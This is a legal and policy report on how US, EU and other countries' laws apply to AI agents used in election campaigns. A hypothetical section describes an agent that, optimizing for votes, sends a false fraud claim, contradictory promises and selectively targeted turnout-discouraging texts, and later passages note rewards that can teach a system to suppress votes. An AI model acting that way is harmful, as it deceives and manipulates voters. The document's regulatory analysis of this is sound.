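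A sponsor's name doesn't tell the voter that software is writing. According to NPR, campaigns in California and North Dakota have to disclose a virtual assistant in their first message, and New Jersey may soon require campaigns to disclose generative AI that gives voters election information. California's bot law, as enacted in 2018, is narrower than NPR's description. It bans using a bot to influence a vote only when the person using it intends to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the message. It also applies to bots that communicate "online", which it defines in terms of public websites and apps, so it may not cover ordinary texts. A campaign can avoid breaking this law by clearly disclosing the bot, as the Wisconsin assistant did by introducing itself.

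Rules on labeling AI-made ads are just as patchy. California's AB 2355 requires political committees to state, "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Federal law requires no AI label, 19 states have no deepfake law, and many of the other states require labels only on deceptive content or close to an election. The Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 AI-made midterm videos by mid-October. More than 70 percent of them didn't disclose the use of AI, but most of those may have been legal.

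### Calls, texts and the New Hampshire robocall

The rules are much stricter for phone calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires callers to get consent before using an autodialer or an "artificial or prerecorded voice" to call a cell phone, and political calls aren't exempt. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A campaign using an AI caller such as Ashley, which phoned Pennsylvania voters in 2023, would therefore need a voter's consent before calling their cell phone.

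People who get an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law willfully. 10,000 calls without consent could therefore cost a campaign $5 million, even if the violations weren't willful. The Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of this law, but a judge could easily conclude without it that a synthetic voice is artificial.

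The FCC has long treated texts as calls. Because a text has no voice, a campaign needs consent to send one only if it uses an autodialer. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited autodialers to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns text people from a list, such as the voter file, so their software generally doesn't qualify. If it did, the 1.1 million Wisconsin texts could have exposed the sender to $550 million in damages.

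Before that decision, many campaigns had a person press "send" for every text so that their software wouldn't count as an autodialer. The custom of having a human send the first message may partly be left over from this period, though federal law now gives campaigns little reason to keep it.

The best-known use of AI in an American election was a set of phone calls that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice. The calls reached thousands of voters on January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, and urged them to save their vote for November. A magician made the recording for $150. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls and described them as a warning about AI.

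The FCC fined Kramer $6 million because the calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, which broke a law on caller ID. The fine was not for the fake voice. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all the state criminal charges, which included voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, even though prosecutors knew who had chosen the words and why. The defense had argued that the primary wasn't a real election, because the national party hadn't sanctioned it, and that Biden wasn't a candidate in it.

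### Threats and lies about voting

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 bars anyone from intimidating, threatening or coercing people for voting or trying to vote, and it can cover lies that frighten people. In 2023 a federal judge found that two political operatives, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, had violated it with robocalls aimed at Black voters. The calls claimed that the police and debt collectors would get the personal details of people who voted by mail. The League of Women Voters sued over the New Hampshire calls under the same law.

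No federal statute specifically bans false information about how to vote. Prosecutors therefore used a civil rights law from 1870 against Douglass Mackey, who in 2016 had posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text. A jury convicted him of conspiring to violate people's rights, but in July 2025 an appeals court threw out the conviction because the government hadn't proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy. Conspiracy requires an agreement between people, so the law is even harder to apply when a campaign's software generates the false information on its own.

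Many states ban lies about when, where or how to vote. Hawaii, for example, prohibits knowingly publishing false information about the "time, date, place, or means of voting", as The Volokh Conspiracy notes. Courts are much more likely to uphold these laws than deepfake bans. The Supreme Court wrote in a 2018 case that it did not doubt states' power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

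### Four texts from one agent

Suppose a candidate for Congress uses an agent that sends four texts without anyone on the campaign reading them first. It falsely tells one voter that the opponent was convicted of fraud. It promises a commuter a wider highway, and promises someone who lives beside the highway that it will stay as it is. It tells a likely supporter of the opponent that the wait at the polling place is two hours, which is true, but the agent sends this information only to the opponent's supporters.

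| Text | Rule that applies | Who could be liable |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about a conviction | Defamation law | The campaign, and perhaps the vendor |
| Conflicting promises | None | Nobody |
| True report of a long wait | None, unless it contains a threat | Nobody |

The opponent could sue for defamation over the first text, but a candidate must prove that the speaker knew the claim was false or had serious doubts about it. The federal misrepresentation ban doesn't apply because the campaign was speaking for itself, and deepfake laws generally don't apply because the claim is only text. Section 230 probably wouldn't protect the vendor, since its own software wrote the claim, but courts have barely tested this.

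United States law doesn't stop the agent from making both promises about the road. In *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a candidate's promise to work for a lower salary. Campaign promises also aren't contracts, so voters who discover the contradiction can only respond by voting for another candidate.

The text about the polling place accurately reports a two-hour wait, so laws against false voting information don't cover it. It isn't a threat either. If the agent had made up the wait, some state laws might apply if they cover that kind of claim, but usually only if someone knew it was false.

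If the agent instead used an AI voice to call the same four people's cell phones without their consent, every call would be illegal, including the one with the accurate message.

### Knowledge and intent when nobody chose the words

An AI agent can't be a defendant. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in a 2026 ruling on the federal hacking law. According to Techdirt, the ruling means that a person does the "accessing", not the AI agent, and the difficulty is identifying that person. Courts would probably reason the same way about a campaign's texts, but the hacking case doesn't settle what the campaign would have to know to be liable.

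That depends on the state of mind each law requires.

| What the law requires | Example | What someone must prove about an unread message |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $500 damages for AI voice calls | The campaign made the call without consent |
| Should have known | Minnesota's deepfake ban | A reasonable campaign would have realized |
| Recklessness | Defamation of a candidate | Somebody seriously doubted the claim and let it go out |
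| Knowledge | Hawaii's ban on false voting information | Somebody knew the information was false |
| Purpose | Federal crime of voter intimidation | Somebody wanted to interfere with voting |

Minnesota's law also requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence the election. This intent would be easy to prove against a campaign, because the agent's purpose is to influence the election, but it is much harder to prove against a platform. When X challenged the law, a judge found no evidence that the company spreads deepfakes with that intent, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

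The false claim about a conviction is a harder case because nobody at the campaign had seen it, so nobody could have doubted it. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit after ChatGPT invented embezzlement allegations against a radio host, partly because the host hadn't shown that the company was at fault. A campaign might argue that, like OpenAI, it had warned users about errors and tried to prevent them.

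That argument gets weaker with time. If the opponent writes to the campaign to correct the claim and the agent repeats it the next day, the campaign can no longer plead ignorance. Logs showing that the agent often made up similar claims would also help the opponent, if someone at the campaign had read them. Choosing a reward that ignores accuracy is probably not enough by itself, because knowing that software makes mistakes is different from doubting a particular claim.

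A rule based on knowledge can therefore discourage a campaign from checking its own system. A campaign that audits its messages and finds false ones becomes liable if it keeps sending them, while one that never checks has a better defense. Courts limit this with the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very likely true and deliberately avoided confirming it. But a campaign that doesn't bother to read 70,000 messages hasn't necessarily done that. A "should have known" standard would remove the advantage of not checking, although courts have been unwilling to let states punish political speech for carelessness alone.

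### Who enforces the rules

The FEC couldn't enforce any of its rules during the midterms. It needs four members to act, and CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* reported that it was down to two. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the commission had gone 19 months without enough members, its longest such stretch in half a century, and would probably dismiss dozens of complaints.

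The Federal Election Commission (FEC) may soon regain its quorum. The Senate planned to vote on December 7, 2026, on a large group of nominees, including two who would restore the quorum, according to Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*. Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* identifies the two as Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, both Republican lawyers. With only four members, though, the commission would need a unanimous vote to find a violation.

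State officials, candidates and people who receive illegal calls can act without the FEC, but the state rules face federal opposition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but Public Citizen reports that the administration and some Republicans in Congress are still pursuing legislation that would. Depending on its wording, such legislation could void state rules on deepfakes and bots while leaving general laws on defamation and election fraud in place.

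Congress hasn't replaced those state rules with federal ones. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which senators from both parties reintroduced in 2025, would ban deceptive AI-generated audio and video of federal candidates. It will expire if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. An earlier bill, the AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024, would have required labels on ads with AI-generated content. Neither bill was designed for an agent that persuades people by text.

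### The free-speech case and the case for records

Civil libertarians would leave most of these gaps open. They argue that officials who can punish false political speech will use that power against their critics. In 1798 Congress made it a crime to publish false statements about the government, and John Adams's administration used the law to prosecute opposition newspaper editors. Today's officials also have a stake in who wins elections. In the Montana complaints, for example, candidates used a deepfake law against a group campaigning against them.

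The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), in a brief supporting the challenge to California's AB 2655, points out that people once feared the printing press, the telegraph and television for similar reasons. It argues that the state acted without evidence of an existing problem and restricted even true speech. To show that a deepfake can be accurate in substance, it cites a report on an attack ad that used the Texas candidate James Talarico's own words.

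The argument is at least as strong for texting agents. A campaign's messages are political speech whether a consultant or a language model drafts them, and a limit on AI would hurt poorly funded challengers more than incumbents with large staffs. Voters can ignore a text or reply "stop", and the measured effects are modest, perhaps 500 votes from a million texts. A ban on "manipulative" messages would be worse than a ban on false ones, because officials would have to decide how persuasive a message may be. Most campaigns would respond to such a vague rule by avoiding anything controversial.

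This is a good case against banning messages. But it relies on opponents being able to answer false speech with true speech, and they can't answer a private text they never see.

Disclosure would address this without forbidding any message. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which freed corporations to spend on elections, eight of nine justices also upheld requirements for ads to name their sponsors. In *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), the Court upheld a rule requiring broadcasters to keep public records of requests to buy political ads. A similar rule could require campaigns to keep their agents' messages and the criteria for choosing who received them, most of which the campaign's software already stores.

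Records may also be more useful than labels. Adam Kuckuk of the National Conference of State Legislatures told Vermont lawmakers that research hadn't clearly shown that AI labels work, and that a label may hurt the campaign using it (Kuckuk, 2025). A record of the four texts would let a reporter find the false claim of a conviction, compare the two promises about the highway, and see that only the opponent's supporters heard about the queue.

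Courts might not accept every version of such a rule. In the AB 2839 case, the judge applied strict scrutiny even to a required label and found that it would "kill the joke" in a parody. In 2019, another federal appeals court blocked a Maryland law that made news websites publish and keep records about political ads. A rule for campaigns would be easier to defend than one for newspapers, since campaigns already report their spending. It would also have to make campaigns leave out or disguise voters' replies, which can reveal their politics, health or finances.

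It would also be difficult to decide when campaigns must publish the records. Immediate publication would let rivals answer false claims before the vote, but it would also let them train their own systems on the most successful messages. If campaigns could wait until after the election, their methods would stay private until then, but any correction would come too late to affect the result.

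## What the law covers in the European Union and elsewhere

The European Union already requires some disclosures that United States law does not. Two of its laws apply to a system that optimizes messages for votes. One regulates political advertising and took full effect on October 10, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. The other, the AI Act, regulates AI systems according to their intended use, and its main duties for election systems start in December 2027.

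### The political advertising regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines political advertising in two ways. A message counts if it comes from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or from someone acting for one, unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else counts if it is both designed and likely to influence an election, voting behavior or lawmaking. Official information about how to vote doesn't count, and neither do opinions expressed in a personal capacity.

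The draft of the European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) confirms that the regulation doesn't cover whether a message is factually correct. A false claim that an opponent has a fraud conviction therefore remains a matter for national law, such as defamation law.

EU law requires publishers to label each political ad as political and name its sponsor. A longer transparency notice states how much the sponsor spent, where the money came from, which election the ad concerns and whether anyone used personal data to target it. Publishers must keep these notices for seven years. Online political ads must also go into a public EU archive once the European Commission builds it. Campaigners were still urging the Commission to do so after Hungary's April 2026 election.

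In the three months before an election, agencies and platforms may sell political advertising services only to EU citizens, non-EU citizens who live permanently in the EU and can vote in that election, and EU-based organizations that are not controlled from outside the EU. Sponsors declare their own status, so a foreign buyer may be able to evade this rule by lying. Sponsors and providers that break the rules on labels or foreign sponsors can be fined up to 6 percent of their annual income, budget or worldwide turnover.

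The strictest rules concern targeting online ads with personal data. A campaign or platform may do this only under three conditions:

1. It collected the data from the person directly, which excludes data from brokers.
2. The person gave explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
3. The targeting doesn't involve profiling with sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion, ethnicity or health.

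The ban in the third condition applies even if people consent. It also covers sensitive traits that software infers from ordinary data, whether or not the inference is correct. A campaign therefore can't choose recipients based on a model's prediction that they support the opponent. Sending only those people an online report of a two-hour wait at a polling place would break this rule, even if the report were true.

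Losing this information probably makes a campaign only slightly less persuasive, because the gains from targeting are usually small. The loss matters more to a campaign that tries to keep opponents from voting, since it has to know who they are.

However, it isn't clear where the ban begins. In March 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, consulted political parties, publishers and researchers to help it draft guidelines on these rules. According to its *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026), participants repeatedly struggled to distinguish permitted personalization from prohibited profiling.

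### Meta and Google leave the market

The largest platforms stopped selling political ads in the EU instead of complying with the regulation. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop, according to Reuters' *Meta to halt political advertising in EU from October, blames EU rules* (2025), and Meta stopped on October 6, 2025. Meta cited "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). But the regulation also limits the use of personal data, on which both companies' advertising businesses depend.

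Hungary was an early test of the bans. Political advertisers there spent roughly €10.6 million on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025, and 87 percent of it came from government-affiliated groups, according to EDMO's *The Houdini Ads*. After the bans, many ads continued in disguise. Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) describes three Facebook pages that posed as lifestyle or news outlets and ran 1,257 ads featuring the justice minister, Bence Tuzson, who was running for parliament. Meta classified 45 of those ads as political. Another page ran only AI-generated videos that played on fear of war, and from February it targeted them at five municipalities in Tuzson's constituency. By mid-February, Meta had removed 15 of that page's 129 ads, reportedly because of violent images.

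Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, lost the election after 16 years in power. Fact-checkers at the outlet Lakmusz argue that the bans did more good than harm by disrupting Fidesz's propaganda, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). Fidesz's side did lose an advantage, but a party can lose after 16 years for many reasons, and some of its ads still ran. Arning's *To Ban or not to Ban* reports that one pro-government group placed 183 ads worth at least €200,000 after the ban.

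In Germany, the bans may have hurt a different set of parties. Who Targets Me, which monitors political ads, estimates in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* that parties and other groups spent about €14 million on online ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75 percent of this (about €385,000), while the Greens spent around ten times as much. Who Targets Me argues that the end of paid ads therefore helped the AfD in the later Saxony-Anhalt state election, since the party relies more on unpaid posts and sympathetic influencers.

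Both arguments assume that the missing ads would have won many votes, but Allcott and colleagues' experiment with American users gives reason to doubt this. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, notes that European parties that spend more on ads tend to win more votes, but attributes this mostly to larger parties having more money. The bans have probably changed campaign methods more than election results.

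The May 2026 parliamentary election in Cyprus provides better evidence on enforcement. Researchers searched ad archives for the names of candidates and parties. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) reports that they found at least 2,457 political ads that got past Meta's checks. On Google, they found one offending advertiser with 15 ads. Much of the difference may be because Meta judged each ad's content, while Google verified the advertiser's identity. But Google also deletes banned ads from its public archive, so the researchers could have missed some.

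Checking advertisers' identities also wouldn't require software to decide which sentences are political. Calabrese (2026), in *EU Regulation on Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising*, recounts charities' reports that under Meta's rules they may be able to write "donate to organisation X" but not "support our work on climate change". Meta's definition of a political ad is broader than the regulation's.

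The main consequence for AI agents may be that campaigns move to channels where such agents are useful. Who Targets Me's *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU* points out that an unpaid post by a politician in Paris may reach voters in Perpignan, hundreds of miles away. A campaign that can no longer buy ads for one district has more reason to message people there directly. Nobody appears to have measured such a shift.

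### How the AI Act treats election systems

The AI Act imposes the most duties on high-risk AI systems, which include those intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. The category excludes systems whose output people aren't directly exposed to, such as tools that organize or optimize a campaign's logistics.

Software that plans canvassers' routes clearly falls under the exception. Simulated voters that help staff choose a slogan probably do too, because real voters never see the simulated answers. A tool that drafts emails is harder to classify, because voters read the model's text if staff send a draft unchanged, but not if staff rewrite it first. The Act doesn't specify how much editing is enough for the exception to apply.

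The company that develops a high-risk system, which the Act calls the provider, must assess its risks, check its training data, test its accuracy, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. Providers of election systems check their own compliance and register the systems in an EU database. A campaign that uses such a system must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't require those people to approve each message.

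A campaign can also take on a provider's duties by turning a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT into a system for persuading voters, because this changes the model's intended purpose. A party that builds a system for its own use has the same duties. General-purpose models aren't high-risk merely because someone could use them to win votes.

These duties were set to start in August 2026. The EU then amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the amendments didn't postpone the disclosure duty for chatbots.

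| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | February 2, 2025 |
| Telling people they are talking to an AI | August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems sold before August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties for election systems | December 2, 2027 |

The high-risk duties will therefore come too late for France's presidential election in spring 2027. Some systems may avoid them for longer, because the Act generally requires systems already on the market to comply only after a significant change in their design. The amendments clarified the scope of this grace period, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published* explains. A closed loop changes its messages constantly, but its developer could argue that the design is the same if the messages change in the way the developer originally planned.

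The ban on manipulation already applies, but only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must also seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

The last condition is the hardest to meet in an election. The Act's preamble mentions harm to physical health, mental health and finances, and it's unclear whether a changed vote would count as harm. The ban fits fundraising better, because a regulator could cite donors' financial losses if a system learned to take large donations from frightened supporters by falsely claiming that the candidate was about to go bankrupt.

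The chatbot rule requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The AI doesn't have to reveal that its goal is to win the person's vote.

### One vote-maximizing system under both laws

Suppose a party pays a vendor to run a system that contacts voters through a messaging app, answers their questions and adjusts its messages to maximize the party's vote share. The table shows how the two laws apply to each step.

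| Step | Advertising regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | No limit, but the party or vendor must disclose its goals if it targets people with personal data | The provider must document it from December 2027 |
| Generation | Political label and sponsor's name, no check on truth | AI disclosure now, high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Targeting and delivery | Explicit consent and no profiling with sensitive data | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
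| Measurement | No specific limit, though privacy law applies to the data | Logging from December 2027 |
| Update | No specific limit | Risk management and human oversight from December 2027 |

The system could still test and improve messages without targeting anyone. It could assign two messages at random, survey the recipients and then send everyone the better one. Ordinary privacy law would apply to the contact list and the survey, but random assignment doesn't use personal data to decide who gets which message. The system would learn which message works better on average, which is most of what it could gain from testing.

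Conversations are harder to classify. Suppose a voter writes, "I'm Catholic and worried about abortion." If the system responds to that concern, it is doing what the voter asked. If it stores the voter's religion and uses it to choose next week's message, that looks like profiling with sensitive data, which the regulation bans even with consent. The law is unclear about cases in between, such as when the system uses the voter's religion to choose its next argument in the same conversation.

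The label and transparency notice requirements don't apply if the party's own staff build and run the system, because they cover only paid advertising services. The regulation's preamble also exempts messages and phone calls when no such service is involved. The targeting rules still apply to in-house work. But under the Commission's final guidelines, *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), as quoted by Calabrese, in-house activities without targeting trigger none of those obligations either.

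An in-house chatbot that answers whoever writes to it would therefore mostly fall outside the advertising regulation. The AI Act would still apply, because it doesn't depend on payment. If the party pays an agency only to write the messages and then sends them itself, the agency has to keep records, but the messages may not need labels under the Commission's draft guidance.

Parties can sometimes write to their members and subscribers without meeting the targeting conditions, but not if they use personal data to select which members receive which message. A party would therefore need its supporters' explicit consent to use a system that learns which of them respond to which fundraising text, even if they had already signed up for its newsletter.

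A voter who asks ChatGPT about a candidate gets the least protection from these laws. Nobody has paid for the answer, and OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT as a tool for influencing elections, so only the chatbot disclosure rule clearly applies. If a campaign pays a firm to publish many web pages for chatbots to draw on, the firm may be providing a political advertising service, but the chatbot's answer still wouldn't carry a political label.

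These rules work only if someone enforces them. In January 2026, Hungary's justice ministry said in response to an information request that it held no data on who enforces the advertising rules or what the penalties are. Liberties concludes that Hungary had appointed no authority and set no penalties three months after the regulation took full effect.

### Rules in five other countries

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court revises its campaign rules before each election. The rules it adopted in 2024 allowed campaigns to use labeled chatbots, but not to simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. A product such as IONCandidate, which answers American voters' texts in the candidate's voice, would probably have broken that rule. The court also banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, and candidates who used them risked losing their registration or their office.

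South Korea bans realistic AI-generated video, images and audio in campaigning during the 90 days before an election, even if they are labeled. Violators face up to seven years in prison. The election commission reported 129 violations in the first three weeks after the ban took effect in January 2024. The ban doesn't cover text, so it doesn't apply to an agent that only sends text messages.

The United Kingdom has no special rule for AI in campaigns. Since November 2023, digital campaign ads and some unpaid material have had to carry an imprint naming whoever is responsible for them. The data protection regulator treats campaign messages as direct marketing, so parties generally need a person's consent before they email or text them. In 2021 it fined the Conservative Party £10,000 over 51 emails to people who had asked not to receive them.

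In October 2025, India's Election Commission told parties to label AI-generated campaign material, with the label covering at least a tenth of the visible area. It also told them to take down misleading AI content within three hours of noticing it and to keep a record of the AI material they produce. These records could help an auditor reconstruct what an agent sent, if the party treats each text as campaign material.

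Canada takes a similar approach to phone calls. Companies that call voters on behalf of campaigns must register with the telecommunications regulator and keep their scripts, along with recordings of automated messages. Canada also had a similar problem with platforms before Europe did. When it required large platforms to keep a public registry of political ads in 2019, Google stopped accepting such ads there.

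None of these rules directly prohibits campaigns from rewarding their software for winning votes. A text-only agent that identifies itself and its sponsor, and contacts only people who have agreed to hear from it, could probably pursue vote share in all five countries. Britain's consent rule may limit such an agent more than any of the rules on AI. Under a rule like Britain's, if only 2 percent of the 1.1 million people that Defend Our Courts texted in Wisconsin had agreed to hear from it, the group could have contacted 22,000. Those people would probably reply more often, but nearly half of them would have to reply to match the roughly 10,000 replies the group got.

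### Whether to regulate the objective

Most of these laws regulate what a message contains, whose data a campaign uses or what the campaign discloses. The AI Act comes closest to regulating what a system optimizes for, because it classifies systems intended to influence votes as high-risk. But it only imposes duties about testing, records and oversight on these systems, and a system can still maximize votes once its provider meets those duties.

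A law could instead forbid campaigns from training or adjusting a system based on its effect on votes. The best argument for such a ban is that a harmful strategy can consist entirely of lawful messages. For instance, each of the conflicting promises about the highway is lawful, and they conflict because the system is rewarded separately for each voter.

The reward is also easier to inspect than the messages. A regulator might have to read 70,000 texts from one campaign, but the software's scoring rule may fit on a page. A rule about rewards would make it easier to hold someone responsible, because somebody chose what the system should maximize even if nobody at the campaign knew about a particular text.

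The main argument against a ban is that winning votes is a legitimate goal and the purpose of any campaign. A consultant who tests two letters and mails the better one has the same goal. AI conversations seem likely to win few votes, so it's hard to justify banning software from doing what the consultant is allowed to do. In the United States, a ban would also face a First Amendment challenge.

A ban would also be easy to evade. A campaign could reward the agent for replies or donations, which partly track support. It could drop the reward and instruct a capable model to win over each voter. Staff could also review the results each week and choose the next week's messages themselves, which would be slower but might produce much the same texts. A law that covered all of these would also cover ordinary campaigning.

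A narrower rule could forbid rewards, such as vote share, that rise when an opponent's supporter stays home. A campaign could instead reward its system for the number of people who say they will vote for its candidate. That number would rise if the system persuaded an opponent's supporter to switch, but not if it persuaded them to stay home. The campaign would lose few tactics it could defend in public, and the system would no longer accidentally learn to discourage people from voting. The rule wouldn't stop the system from lying or making conflicting promises.

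European law already requires some disclosure of objectives. Those who use personal data to target online political ads must explain their "targeting goals" to the people who see the ads. From December 2027, providers of high-risk AI systems must also document what each system is designed to optimize for, though this information goes to regulators, not voters.

A declared objective may differ from what the system learns. For example, a vendor could truthfully state that its system maximizes "voter engagement" even if angry replies earn the highest scores. A regulator would need to compare the declaration with the system's logs, but the AI Act doesn't clearly require those logs to include rejected drafts and their scores.
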